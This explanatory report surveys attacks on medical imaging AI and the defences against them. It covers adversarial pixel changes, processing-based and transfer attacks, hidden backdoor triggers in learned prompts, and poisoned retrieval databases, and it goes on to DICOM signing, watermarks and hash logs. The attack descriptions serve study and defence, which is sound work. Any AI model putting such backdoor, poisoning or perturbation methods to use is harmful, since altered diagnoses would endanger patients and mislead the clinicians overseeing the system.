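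Extra images can also mislead models. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), a study from November, researchers showed three frontier models an artificial clinical photograph together with a real X-ray that did not match it. The models then described features that were not in the photograph, and the paper gives examples. No one had added text to the images, so removing text from them would not have prevented these errors.

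## Altered pixels and poisoned training images

Making thousands of pixels in a scan slightly lighter or darker can reverse a model's diagnosis, as a false word in the margin can. Researchers call this kind of pixel change adversarial, and it is much harder to find than a false word, which anyone can see by looking closely. Someone who can tamper with a model's training images, or the documents it looks up, can instead cause the model itself to make mistakes, which is called data poisoning.

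### Why a small change can be enough

Let x be the image, written as a list of brightness values with one for each pixel, and let f(x) be the model's answer. An adversarial change d is a second list of the same length that somebody adds to the first. It has to meet two conditions:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

|d| ≤ L at every pixel

The first condition requires the model's output to change when d is added. The second keeps the change at each pixel within a limit L, small enough that a person sees the same picture. Some researchers limit the total change instead, or require a minimum computed similarity score.

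A toy model shows how such small changes can add up. It multiplies each of the 50,176 pixel values in a 224-by-224 image, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and classifies the image as cancer if the total is above zero. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total increases it by 50,176 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.002. The coordinated shifts therefore have about 224 times the effect, although both look equally faint.

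Real models are far more complicated than the toy model, but researchers generally attribute their vulnerability to adversarial changes to the parts that behave in this additive way (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*). The toy model also suggests why a scanner's ordinary noise almost never produces an adversarial change by accident.

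### The first medical tests

Finlayson and colleagues at Harvard and MIT built one program to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another to detect collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma in magnified pictures of skin. They altered the test pictures in several ways. The table shows the percentage of pictures each program classified correctly.

| Test pictures | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
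|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint change, made with full access to the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint change, made on a separately trained program | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Visible patch copied from another picture | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The third row matters most for hospitals, because an outsider would rarely have full access to a commercial product. The test favored the attacker, since the separate program had the same design as the target. However, the team argues that an attacker could often guess the right design, because most successful medical image programs of the time started from one of a few standard ones.

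The crude patch harmed the chest X-ray program more than its 92.1 per cent accuracy suggests. The program's area under the curve fell from 94 to 54, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. Most of the X-rays probably showed no collapsed lung, so a program that called nearly all of them normal would still have had high accuracy.

The team also designed visible patches that worked on any picture and cut accuracy to below 10 per cent in every test. Someone could fix such a patch to the lens of a retina camera. The camera would then save the altered picture as its original, and a hash taken at that moment would match the altered picture.

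A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, illustrated the problem with one picture of a harmless mole. A program classified the mole as benign with more than 99 per cent confidence, then as malignant with 100 per cent confidence after a faint change to the picture.

Other teams tried similar attacks on more kinds of scan. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, a 2022 paper, reports that accuracy fell by up to 75 per cent on skin pictures, 90 per cent on COVID-19 scans and 30 per cent on mammograms. The altered mammograms scored below 0.2 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so a radiologist would probably have noticed the changes. In a lung study, changing a single pixel reduced the program's accuracy by only 2 or 3 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for changing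 the whole picture.

### Ordinary processing, chosen to mislead

Scans also change for legitimate reasons before they reach a model. Scanners leave uneven brightness, viewing software applies a window, and export programs shrink and compress the picture. In March 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues, a different team from the makers of MedForge, tested the effect of choosing the most damaging settings for these steps (*CoDA*).

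For each picture, the software tried many combinations of shading, display and compression. It kept only the results that a computed measure rated as similar to the original, then chose the one that pushed the model furthest towards the wrong answer. This search used the model's scores and needed no access to its inner workings. The targets were four medical models built like CLIP, which match a picture to the closest phrase. Each model classified 200 scans of each type as showing disease or not. Half of the scans showed disease, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

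| Model and scan | Unaltered | Altered, similarity at least 0.9 | Altered, similarity at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP, brain MRI | 81.5 | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| BioMed-CLIP, chest X-ray | 64.0 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| BioMed-CLIP, abdominal CT | 57.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Rad-CLIP, brain MRI | 93.0 | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| Rad-CLIP, chest X-ray | 85.5 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Rad-CLIP, abdominal CT | 50.0 | 44.0 | 30.0 |

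*Percentage of scans classified correctly.*

Careless handling would push a model's accuracy towards 50 per cent, the level of chance. Scores of 22 or 28 per cent are well below that, which shows that the search was steering the models to wrong answers. The table's results are therefore a worst case, not the effect of routine handling. Rad-CLIP's accuracy on CT was already at about chance before any images were altered.

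Changing the display settings did the most damage of any single step. The worst choice of window and contrast cut BioMed-CLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 64.0 to 33.0 per cent, while the worst resizing and compression cut it only to 60.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of changes do more harm than any single step. That may be true, but their comparison can't test it, because the headline figures take the most damaging of seven options for each picture, and three of the seven are the single steps.

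The team then asked multimodal models whether each picture could plausibly have come from a scanner and its software. Models from the GPT and Gemini families were fairly reliable on unaltered scans but much worse on altered ones, and they were often confident when wrong. The two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0 on all three types of altered scan, as would a model that called every picture genuine. The question was hard because the alterations imitate steps that real scans go through.

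The team partly repaired a model by adding a small layer trained only on unaltered images. This recovered some of the lost accuracy but left a clear gap on X-rays and CT. They tested the repair on images they had already altered, so an attacker who could search for new alterations against the repaired model would probably do better.

### Changes that carry over to unseen models

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues tested altered medical images on six models that were not used to make the alterations (*When Background Matters*, April 2026). They scored each result from 0 to 1, based on how far the diagnosis went wrong, as judged by a language model, and how similar the image stayed to the original. InternVL, an open model, was the most easily misled, scoring 0.67. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 0.41, and MedVLM-R1, a small medical model, scored 0.34.

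The team attributes the lower scores to the models reasoning in steps before they answer. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. The paper's text gives 0.225 as the best earlier score against GPT-5, but its table lists an earlier score of 0.33, so the advance over earlier methods is smaller than the text suggests.

The claim that doctors can't see the changes is weaker still. Three medical interns rated how well the images kept their quality, and the average was 3.5, presumably out of 5. That is better than the 3.1 and 1.5 of two earlier methods, but well below what invisible changes should score.

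Simple defences helped more than the paper's emphasis implies. Adding random noise to the pictures or running them through a cleaning program cut the attack's success rate from 0.75 to about 0.51 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and from 0.68 to about 0.32 against a medical version of Llama.

### What a sturdier model costs

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training images and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tried it in *SafeMed-R1* on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, using about 89,000 image-question pairs from eight kinds of imaging.

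| Version of the model | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Tuned on ordinary medical pictures | 95.4 | 26.1 |
| Tuned on altered medical pictures as well | 92.8 | 82.3 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly.*

Ordinary tuning made the model much more accurate and apparently much easier to mislead. The figures for the released version seem to come from a smaller sample, so the size of the difference between the released and tuned versions is uncertain.

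The protection cost 2.7 points on unaltered pictures, or about 27 more wrong answers in every 1,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. The hardened model gains 56.2 points on altered pictures and loses 2.7 on the rest, so the two versions give equally many correct answers when the altered share p satisfies

56.2 × p = 2.7 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 4.5 per cent. If fewer than about 1 picture in 22 has been altered, the ordinary model is right more often. This counts every mistake as equally bad, and a hospital might reasonably care more about a mistake that somebody planned. But no one has suggested that 1 scan in 22 is under attack.

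The 82.3 per cent figure is also favourable because the team tested the model only against the kind of change it had trained on. They lacked the computing power to try other kinds.

They also describe a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee, called randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain total size can overturn it:

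R = (s ÷ 2) × (z(a) − z(b))

Here s is the strength of the noise, a and b are the shares of copies that gave the most common and second most common answers, and z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. R is the largest safe change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If s is a quarter of the brightness range, which is heavy grain, and the vote splits 90 to 10, then z(a) is 1.28, z(b) is −1.28, and R is 0.32. Spread evenly over a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a change of 0.14 per cent of the range per pixel, about a third of a grey step. The toy example used a change seven times as large. Pramana and colleagues say the method still takes too much computation for large models at a realistic medical workload, since the model must answer each question many times.

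### How an archive reaches a training set

Hospitals share or publish de-identified scans paired with their reports or diagnoses, and developers train models on the pairs. Some systems also keep the pairs in a database. When a doctor submits a new scan, the software finds the most similar stored scan and adds its report to the model's prompt.

An altered scan or report in an archive can harm its own patient and later, if a model is trained on it, other patients too. Correcting the archive doesn't correct copies that have already left it.

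The simplest poisoned example is a picture with the wrong diagnosis attached, and enough of them make a model less accurate. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is more selective. The attacker adds the same mark to some of the training pictures and gives all of them the diagnosis of his or her choice, so the model learns to link the two. With t for the mark, the finished model behaves like this:

f(x) = the usual answer

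f(x + t) = the attacker's answer, for almost any x

An adversarial change is usually tailored to one image and leaves the model unaltered. A backdoor is put into the model during training, after which a single mark triggers it in nearly any image. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that testing the model's accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal a backdoor, and that there are few detection tools a hospital's security staff could install. Software that screens collections for artificial X-rays wouldn't do this job, because a poisoned example can be a real scan.

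### Hidden triggers in medical models

A hospital can adapt a general medical model to one job by training only a learned prompt, a short run of numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), published in November, studied learned prompts with hidden triggers. A hospital could get one from a dishonest company that trains prompts for customers, or download one from a public repository.

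The researchers tested four medical image-text models on collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides, in 12 combinations. In 10 of them, the trigger produced the chosen answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most three points lower than with a clean prompt in all but one case, where it fell from 58.5 to 47.2 per cent. A hospital with a clean prompt for comparison would notice that drop. The trigger combined a faint pattern with a small visible patch in one corner of the picture, so a careful person could have seen part of it.

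Some of the triggers also worked on models they were not made for. When a prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP were used on BioMedCLIP, their success rate fell by less than 10 points, but those made for BioMedCLIP worked much less well on MedCLIP.

Khan and colleagues then compared defences. Blurring or compressing the incoming image needs no training. Their own repair method trains a new prompt on a small set of trusted images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. The table shows percentages for four of the 12 combinations.

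| Model and pictures | Trigger works: no defence | Blur | JPEG compression | New prompt | Accuracy on ordinary pictures: no defence | JPEG compression | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 99.6 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 5.1 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 83.3 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 100 | 91.4 | 88.4 | 54.4 | 84.1 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| PLIP, bowel tissue | 98.2 | 66.2 | 55.5 | 21.2 | 87.8 | 84.6 | 94.3 |
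| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 82.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 90.5 |

Compression lowered BioMedCLIP's accuracy by 10 points, and the trigger still worked on 88 per cent of images. The new prompt weakened the trigger most in 9 of the 12 combinations, but the trigger's success rate still ranged from 5 to 67 per cent across all 12. The team has not yet tested the prompt against an attacker who expects it.

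Images that carry an ordinary backdoor's trigger tend to form a separate group in the model's internal representations, and some detectors look for that group. The triggered images in this study did not form one, probably because the backdoor also depended on the prompt, so those detectors may miss it.

### Poisoned look-up databases

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested attacks on the databases that medical AI models search for reference material. They built databases from public collections of X-rays and tissue images and planted false entries that made up less than 1 per cent of each. The planted images looked normal but came up unusually often in searches, and the reports attached to them contained errors that a doctor might find plausible.

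Across five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, performance fell by an average of 8.78 per cent. The software retrieved no false entry for most questions, so the average understates the effect on the rest. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC, scored so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5 got 61 without look-up and 73 with a clean database. It got 50 on the questions for which the software retrieved a false entry. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, but the comparison suggests that a poisoned look-up can be worse than none.

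These results come from systems that retrieved one entry per question. Retrieving five would give the model more genuine reports to weigh against a false one, but it would also retrieve false ones more often. The team tried filters that remove odd-looking images, odd-looking text, or images that don't match their reports, and none made much difference. They tested only 2D images, not CT or MRI volumes.

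### How realistic these attacks are

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no adversarial attack of this advanced kind in health care in 2019, and none of the later studies describes one. Models also make many mistakes without being attacked. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models simple questions about normal and unusual anatomy. The models' average score fell from 71 per cent on the normal cases to 28 per cent on the unusual ones, on which three medical students scored 83 per cent. When shown a patient whose kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96 per cent of the time.

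Access to the model is a small obstacle if the hospital uses an open one, because the attacker can download a copy and practise in private. If the product is closed, the attacker has to develop the pixel changes on another model and hope they also work on the target. The results from April suggest that they work less well on the stronger closed models. Poisoning the training images avoids this problem, but the hidden trigger has no effect until somebody puts the mark on the patient's scan. The attacker therefore needs to reach both the model's supply chain and the hospital's images.

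The change must also still work after the scan is converted for the model. Most experiments alter the converted picture just before the model receives it, and an attacker in a hospital would need control of the conversion software to do that. Someone who alters the stored CT file instead has to allow for the choice of slices, the window, the resizing and any compression. For example, if a lung window 1,500 Hounsfield units wide is converted to 256 greys, each grey step covers about 6 units, so a change of two steps means altering the file by about 12 units. A radiologist who switches to a soft-tissue window 400 units wide would see the same change as nearly eight steps, which might look like unexplained grain.

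Simpler tampering often works as well. A single false word in the picture can be enough, as the tests on skin lesions showed, and the attacker does not need to know how the model works. The attacker could also send another patient's scan. An adversarial change is harder to detect, because there is no text for a filter to find and the picture still shows the right patient's anatomy if somebody compares it with earlier images.

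Such concealment helps an attacker little where a radiologist also reads the scan, because the radiologist sees the true anatomy and can overrule the model. It helps most where a program's output triggers a payment and nobody checks the image. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a program classifies it as suspicious. They suggest that dishonest doctors would start by submitting pictures of other patients' moles, and would turn to faint changes to the image only once the insurer began checking whose mole it was. Borderline moles would suit them best, because even an expert reviewer couldn't say that the program had been wrong.

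## Signing images and recording where they came from

A pixel change too faint for a radiologist to see still changes a file's hash. If scanners signed every image, checking the signature could expose an adversarial change, a forged nodule or false text in the margin, no matter how convincing the forgery was. Tordjman and colleagues, in whose study radiologists often mistook artificial X-rays for real ones, have called for hospitals to sign images.

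DICOM has supported digital signatures since September 2001, when its standards committee completed the amendment *Digital Signatures* (2001). A signature stays in the file, so it also works for scans that a patient carries on a disc, whereas TLS protects a scan only as it travels between two machines.

### How signing and checking work

The relation between the signature S and the file is

S = Sign(secret key, Hash(selected fields and pixels))

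DICOM (2025), a proposal to update the standard's wording, sets out the steps for signing an image. The scanner's software chooses the fields to sign, writes them out in a fixed order and encoding, and calculates the hash. It then uses the secret key to turn the hash into the signature S. It stores S in the file along with the list of signed fields, the hash method, the encoding, the date and the signer's certificate.

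To check the signature, a viewer reads the list of signed fields, writes out those fields from the file it received, and calculates its own hash. It then uses the public key in the certificate to test whether the signature S matches that hash.

RSA, the signature method in the current standard, does this with powers and remainders. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 33 and 3, and only the signer knows the number 7. If the hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The viewer calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has changed a pixel and the file now hashes to 9, the viewer still gets 4 from the signature and the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret 7 from such small numbers, but real keys have hundreds of digits, and today's computers can't do the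 calculation.

The viewer must also check that an authority the hospital trusts issued the certificate, and that the certificate belongs to one of the hospital's scanners. Otherwise a forger could alter the scan, sign it with a new key and attach a certificate for that key.

The date in the file comes from the signer's own clock, so it is weak evidence of when the signing happened. For stronger evidence, the software can send S to an outside timestamp service, which returns a signed statement of the time.

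### What a signature leaves out

DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) lists the minimum data a scanner must sign if it signs images, including the study, series and image identifiers, the creation time, equipment details, any overlays and annotations, and the pixels. The list omits the patient's name, so somebody could swap the names on two scans without invalidating a signature that covers only the minimum. It also omits the part of an ordinary CT file that holds the pixel size, so measurements are probably unprotected unless the manufacturer signs more.

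Some parts of a file can't be signed. The hash leaves out fields whose type the software doesn't recognise, which may include a manufacturer's private fields. It also leaves out the preamble, so a program hidden there would not affect the signature.

Each signature also covers only one file. A chest CT of 600 slices has 600 signatures, and if somebody deletes the five slices that show a tumour, the other 595 still verify. DICOM partly addresses this by letting a report list the images it refers to, with a hash or signature for each, so a reader can notice that one is missing or different. An extra slice, such as the one Yazdanmehr inserted into a series, would have no valid signature from the scanner. But signing is optional, so a viewer would accept the slice as an ordinary unsigned image unless the hospital had configured it to expect signatures from that scanner. For the same reason, deleting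 a signature could be as useful to an intruder as forging one.

Under DICOM's authorisation profile, a technician or doctor who approves an image can also add a signature, and anyone can later check that the pixels are the ones that person approved. A file can hold several signatures, each covering its own list of fields.

### One chest CT from scanner to AI model

Suppose the scanner adds two signatures to each slice of a chest CT. One covers the pixels and every other field that DICOM allows to be signed, and the other covers only the pixels. These are two extremes, and neither is the standard's minimum. The table shows whether each signature, if made just before a step, would still verify after it.

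| Step | Signature over everything | Signature over pixels only | What a fresh signature would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive stores an exact copy | Verifies | Verifies | The archive received this version |
| Clerk corrects the patient's name | Fails | Verifies | The archive held the scan under the new name |
| Archive compresses the file without loss | Verifies after decompression, if no field has changed | Verifies after decompression | The archive held this version after compression |
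| Remote-reading service compresses it with loss | Fails | Fails | The service produced this version |
| Research office removes the patient's identity | Fails | Verifies if nobody has edited the pixels | The office released this copy |
| Program converts a slice for an AI model | Fails | Fails | The program produced this picture |

Some systems add or strip spaces at the end of a text field when they pass a file on, which invalidates the full signature even though no information has changed. DICOM therefore allows two ways of handling signed files. A system can guarantee that it passes on every field unchanged, including signatures. Otherwise, under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), it should check the signatures on arrival where possible, remove any that may have become invalid, and sign the file again.

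When an archive signs a file again after a name is corrected, it may sign only what it was able to verify when the file arrived, which doesn't include the new name. The clerk who made the correction would have to vouch for it, preferably with a personal signature. The new signature also means that the doctor has to trust the archive. A forger previously needed the scanner's key, but now control of the archive is enough, because the archive would sign whatever the forger had put there. Keeping the scanner's original file beside the corrected one avoids this problem but takes some extra storage.

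A signature that covers only the pixels stays valid when a clerk corrects the patient's name, but it would also stay valid if somebody copied the pixels and signature into another patient's file. DICOM's minimum set of signed fields is a sensible compromise. It leaves out the name, so a clerk can correct a spelling, but includes the image's identifiers, which the hospital can match with the original order.

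Lossless compression stores the same pixel values in less space. If the scanner hashed the uncompressed values, the viewer can decompress the file and repeat the calculation. If the scanner hashed the compressed form, the signature can fail if another system later divides the same compressed data into different pieces. Lossy compression changes the pixel values, so a signature made beforehand will fail however the data is encoded.

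Removing the patient's identity changes hundreds of fields, and the research office has a reason to delete even the pixel signature, because its certificate may name the hospital. However, Eichelberg and colleagues explain that DICOM lets the office encrypt the removed values and store them in the research copy. Someone with the right key can then restore the original file. If the restoration is exact and the stored values include the scanner's signature, they can also check that signature again.

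Converting an image for the model discards the most information. In Shahriyar and colleagues' tests of research submissions, the software turned each X-ray into a greyscale picture with a longest side of 256 pixels, padded it to a square and copied it into three colour channels. The same treatment would leave a 512-by-512 CT slice with a quarter of its pixels. A signature by the conversion program shows that the program made the picture, but not that the conversion was correct. It would be better to record the settings, the software version and the hash of the signed original. Anyone with the original could then repeat the conversion and compare the results, though a new software version might round some numbers differently and cause a false alarm.

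### Why few hospitals use signatures

Few scanners supported signatures in 2020, and there appears to be no published count of how many sign images today. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* describes vendor and hospital support for DICOM's security features as surprisingly limited. The post is weak evidence about signatures because it covers DICOM security in general and MedCrypt sells security products to device manufacturers.

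Zhang, Ge and colleagues point out in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft revised in March 2026, that DICOM's signature rules are many years old and still call for a 1993 certificate format that most certification authorities no longer support. Few hospitals have probably been signing images, since otherwise somebody would have insisted on a newer format long ago. The current edition of DICOM also still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash methods for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest signer could prepare such a pair, sign one file and later present the other as the signed one. Creating a file that matches the hash of a scan somebody else has already signed is much harder.

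The draft would add new profiles with stronger hashes, a current certificate format and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. It would also add elliptic-curve signatures, a newer method with shorter keys. Signing would remain optional. The working group has not decided how to handle old signatures. Under its preferred approach, a product that supports only the new profiles could not check them, but manufacturers could choose to support both the old and new profiles.

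Neither software nor file size is the obstacle to signing images. The free toolkit DCMTK can create and check scanner signatures, as OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents. A CT slice takes up about 524,000 bytes, while a 3,072-bit RSA signature takes 384 and a certificate perhaps 2,000, so signing adds less than half a per cent.

Managing the keys is harder. DICOM lets each hospital decide how to issue, check and distribute certificates. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, a 2007 paper, attributed the slow uptake of digital signatures to the lack of a widely used certificate system. Installation or service engineers typically put the key on the scanner. The hospital then has to replace the certificate before it expires, cancel it if somebody steals the key, and keep enough information to check scans that may be 20 years old. It also needs proof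 that those old scans were signed while the certificate was valid, which is the main use of the outside timestamp.

Signing is harder to add to old scanners because normally only the manufacturer can change their software. A hospital could put a separate signing device behind such a scanner, much as it can add an encryption gateway. The device would sign whatever it received, so an image altered on the cable between the scanner and the device would still get a valid signature.

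Viewers must then check the signatures, and the hospital must decide what happens when a check fails. At present most failures would probably come from archives that had trimmed a text field or compressed a file. Blocking these scans could delay treatment in an emergency, and radiologists would learn to ignore a warning that appeared on every tenth scan. Hospitals could start more cautiously by checking signatures overnight and sending the failures to the archive's staff.

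### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the pixels. It can survive the loss of all the metadata, and some kinds show which part of an image was edited. A signature can't show this, because it fails the same way whether one pixel has changed or all of them. However, adding a watermark alters the scan.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriOrigin*, propose a watermark that software can remove exactly. The program, published in November, divides the pixels like the squares of a chessboard. Call the black squares x and the white squares o. One neural network, f, uses the black squares to calculate changes to the white ones, and a second network, g, uses the altered white squares to calculate changes to the black ones:

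o′ = o + f(x)

x′ = x + g(o′)

To undo this, the program runs the networks in the opposite order:

x = x′ − g(o′)

o = o′ − f(x)

The subtraction is exact because each network receives the same input both times. The team rounds every change to a whole number and hides in the image a record of any values that went out of range.

The program adds two signals, a 100-bit message that can identify the source and a pattern that reveals edits. The team tried it on 76 CT images and 24 MRI images and recovered every original bit for bit. They then planted two to four edits in each image and compared the areas that the program marked with the true ones, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

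F1 = 2 × overlap ÷ (marked area + edited area)

VeriOrigin scored 0.952 on CT, against 0.872 for GenPTW, the best of the rival programs. On MRI it scored 0.715, below GenPTW's 0.750. The team calls its method fragile on MRI because the images were smooth and had little fine detail in which to hide the signal. The test was narrow because all the CT images came from one series, all the MRI images came from one patient's brain study, and the planted edits were simple rectangles rather than generated nodules.

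Compression can also lower the score. On photographs, JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered it from 0.998 to 0.869. On images of documents, where the edits were small, even milder compression at quality 90 lowered it from 0.955 to 0.319. A small nodule in a compressed scan may be closer to the document case.

The paper's own figures also suggest that nobody should diagnose from a CT scan while the watermark is in it. VeriOrigin was built for pictures with 256 brightness levels, and it alters 16-bit scans in steps of 257 stored units. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.34 decibels for the CT images, from which the typical change follows:

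65,535 ÷ 10^(36.34 ÷ 20) ≈ 1,000 units

In most CT files one stored unit is one Hounsfield unit, so the typical change is as large as the difference between water and air. Part of that change is a uniform shift, but even a single step of 257 units is more than half the width of a normal soft-tissue window. The ratio looks good only because the formula uses the full 16-bit range, most of which a CT scan doesn't use.

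Every viewer would need software to remove the watermark before displaying the scan, and the restored copy would have no protection. An intruder with the same software might also remove the watermark, edit the scan and put the watermark back. A signature doesn't have this weakness as long as the key stays secret.

### Hash logs, blockchains and content credentials

A hospital can keep a list of hashes instead of modifying the scans. When a study arrives, a program calculates a hash of each file and writes it to a log on a separate machine. Later it can recalculate the hash and compare it with the logged one. This works with every scanner, however old, and a hash of the whole file also covers the preamble.

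The log has to be harder to alter than the archive. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a server holding audit records is itself an attractive target. One protection is to include the previous hash in each new one:

h(n) = Hash(h(n − 1), entry n)

Anyone who rewrites an old log entry has to recalculate every later hash. If the hospital sends the latest hash to another organisation each evening, the rewritten log will no longer match the hash held there.

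The program can also combine the hashes of a study's slices into a single value. It hashes each slice, then hashes the results in pairs until one remains, which takes ten rounds of pairing for 600 slices. Changing, adding or removing a slice changes the final value, so this method detects additions and removals that signing each file separately can miss.

A blockchain is a chained log that many machines copy, with a procedure for agreeing on each new entry. It stops a single administrator from rewriting the record, but adds little for a hospital that already deposits its hashes elsewhere. *Provenance-Driven Reliable Semantic Medical Image Vector Reconstruction via Lightweight Blockchain-Verified Latent Fingerprints* (Rasheed and Al-Mamun, 2025) describes a prototype that verified every image in its tests, at about 204 milliseconds each. At that rate, verifying a 600-slice CT one slice at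 a time would take about two minutes.

Their prototype is designed to repair damaged images with a neural network and record each repair in the blockchain. The repaired images scored at least 0.86 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, so an image can have a valid entry and still differ from what the scanner produced. *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption with image-specific post-quantum key management*, a proposal from May 2026, combines compression, encryption and blockchain checks. Near-lossless compression changes some pixel values slightly, so a scanner's own signature would fail on the decompressed scan.

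Content Credentials attach a signed history to a file, and each editing program can add an entry. They come from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and are best known from photographs and video. In a hospital they might suit the ordinary image files made for AI models, which have no place for a DICOM signature. But software that doesn't support them may drop the history when it saves the picture, and the saved file then looks like one that never had a history.

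Shahriyar and colleagues tested how a research collection could handle such gaps. Their registry recorded whether outside evidence supported each image's claimed origin, and whether the submitter presented it as a real examination or an artificial image. In a replay with eight X-rays and 24 combinations of claims and purposes, the registry rejected every unsupported claim of a real examination and admitted images that submitters had declared artificial. The replay was more a check of the registry's logic than a measurement, because the researchers had specified which claims had support.

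When one collection exported its records and another imported them, one import program still treated images as trusted after the proof had been lost in the transfer, while another that checked hashes marked them "unknown". Adding the tests for image quality and artificial origin to the registry cut the number of verified genuine examinations it accepted from four out of four to two. The registry ran only in a laboratory and was not connected to a hospital archive or to C2PA signing hardware.

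| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Changes between two machines | Protection ends on arrival |
| DICOM signature | Changes to signed fields or pixels since signing | Needs key management and viewers that check; routine edits break it |
| Watermark | Where somebody edited the picture | Alters the scan; unreliable on smooth images |
| Content Credentials | Changes to the file, and its recorded history | Software may drop the record |
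| Hash log | Any change since the entry, including missing slices | Needs a well-protected log and a new entry for each correction |
| Blockchain | The same, plus attempts to rewrite the log | Many machines to run for a small gain |

### True when signed?

The main objection to relying on signatures is that none of these methods can show that a scan was accurate to begin with, and a signature on false data verifies like any other. The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on when the tampering takes place.

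Mirsky and colleagues installed their device between a hospital scanner's workstation and the network. If the workstation had signed each slice before sending it, a viewer could have detected any change the device made. If the archive had signed the slices on arrival, the altered slices would have received valid signatures. Signing closer to the detector leaves less room for tampering but can't eliminate it, because a patch on a camera's lens or a wrong choice from the worklist comes before any signature.

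Fraud by the owner of the equipment is even harder to prevent by signing, because the owner also controls the key. Thomas O'Lear, who ran the company that billed for X-rays it had never taken, could have signed all of its files. Signing would still have made the fraud more difficult to carry out. O'Lear presented the same image several times, and exact copies have the same pixel hash, even under different names. An outside timestamp would also have prevented him from passing off images created during the audit as old ones.

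Signatures reduce the number of people who could have altered a scan undetected. Without them, anyone who could reach the network, the archive or a backup in the years since the scan could have done it. If the scanner signs its images and viewers check the signatures, only people who controlled the scanner before it signed or could have obtained its key remain. This helps hospitals because most of the demonstrated attacks go through the network or the archive.

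Signing helps insurers and research collections less, because a dishonest sender may hold the key. In that case, evidence that an examination took place has to come from sources the sender doesn't control. An insurer that doubts a signed X-ray, for example, could check the referring doctor's order or ask the patient whether they had one.

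## What to trust when a model reads the scan

A valid signature identifies the machine or person that signed a scan, but a multimodal model receives more than the scan. Its input may include text in the image, DICOM fields, earlier reports, results from other programs and the doctor's question. A radiologist usually sees these in separate windows, while the model receives them together. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a radiologist at University Hospital Basel, warned at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that instructions and data "blur together" in language models.

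A trust boundary is a point where data pass from one party's control to another's and should be checked. In a hospital, these points usually lie between machines, such as where a scan is sent to a remote reader. A multimodal model combines every party's input in a single prompt, where ordinary software can't control how one party's text affects the model's reading of another's image. The checks therefore have to happen before the inputs are combined or when somebody acts on the answer.

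Some models can also write to hospital systems. Older detection tools only marked suspicious spots, whereas an AI agent might draft the report, move a patient up the worklist or order a follow-up scan. According to *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, hospital record systems and archives were not designed for two-way exchange with outside algorithms. If a model's wrong report enters the record, the model may receive it as an earlier finding the next time the patient has a scan. In Lee and colleagues' tests, false earlier reports changed many correct answers.

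### Sorting the inputs

| Input | Who supplies it | How to check it | What it should influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Scanner, then archive and conversion program | Signature, logged hash, earlier scans | Findings |
| Text inside the picture | Scanner, technologist, or anyone who has edited the file | Text detection, comparison with metadata | Side of the body and position only |
| Metadata | Registration staff, scanner, archive staff | Comparison with the order; limits on plausible values | Identity, display settings, measurements |
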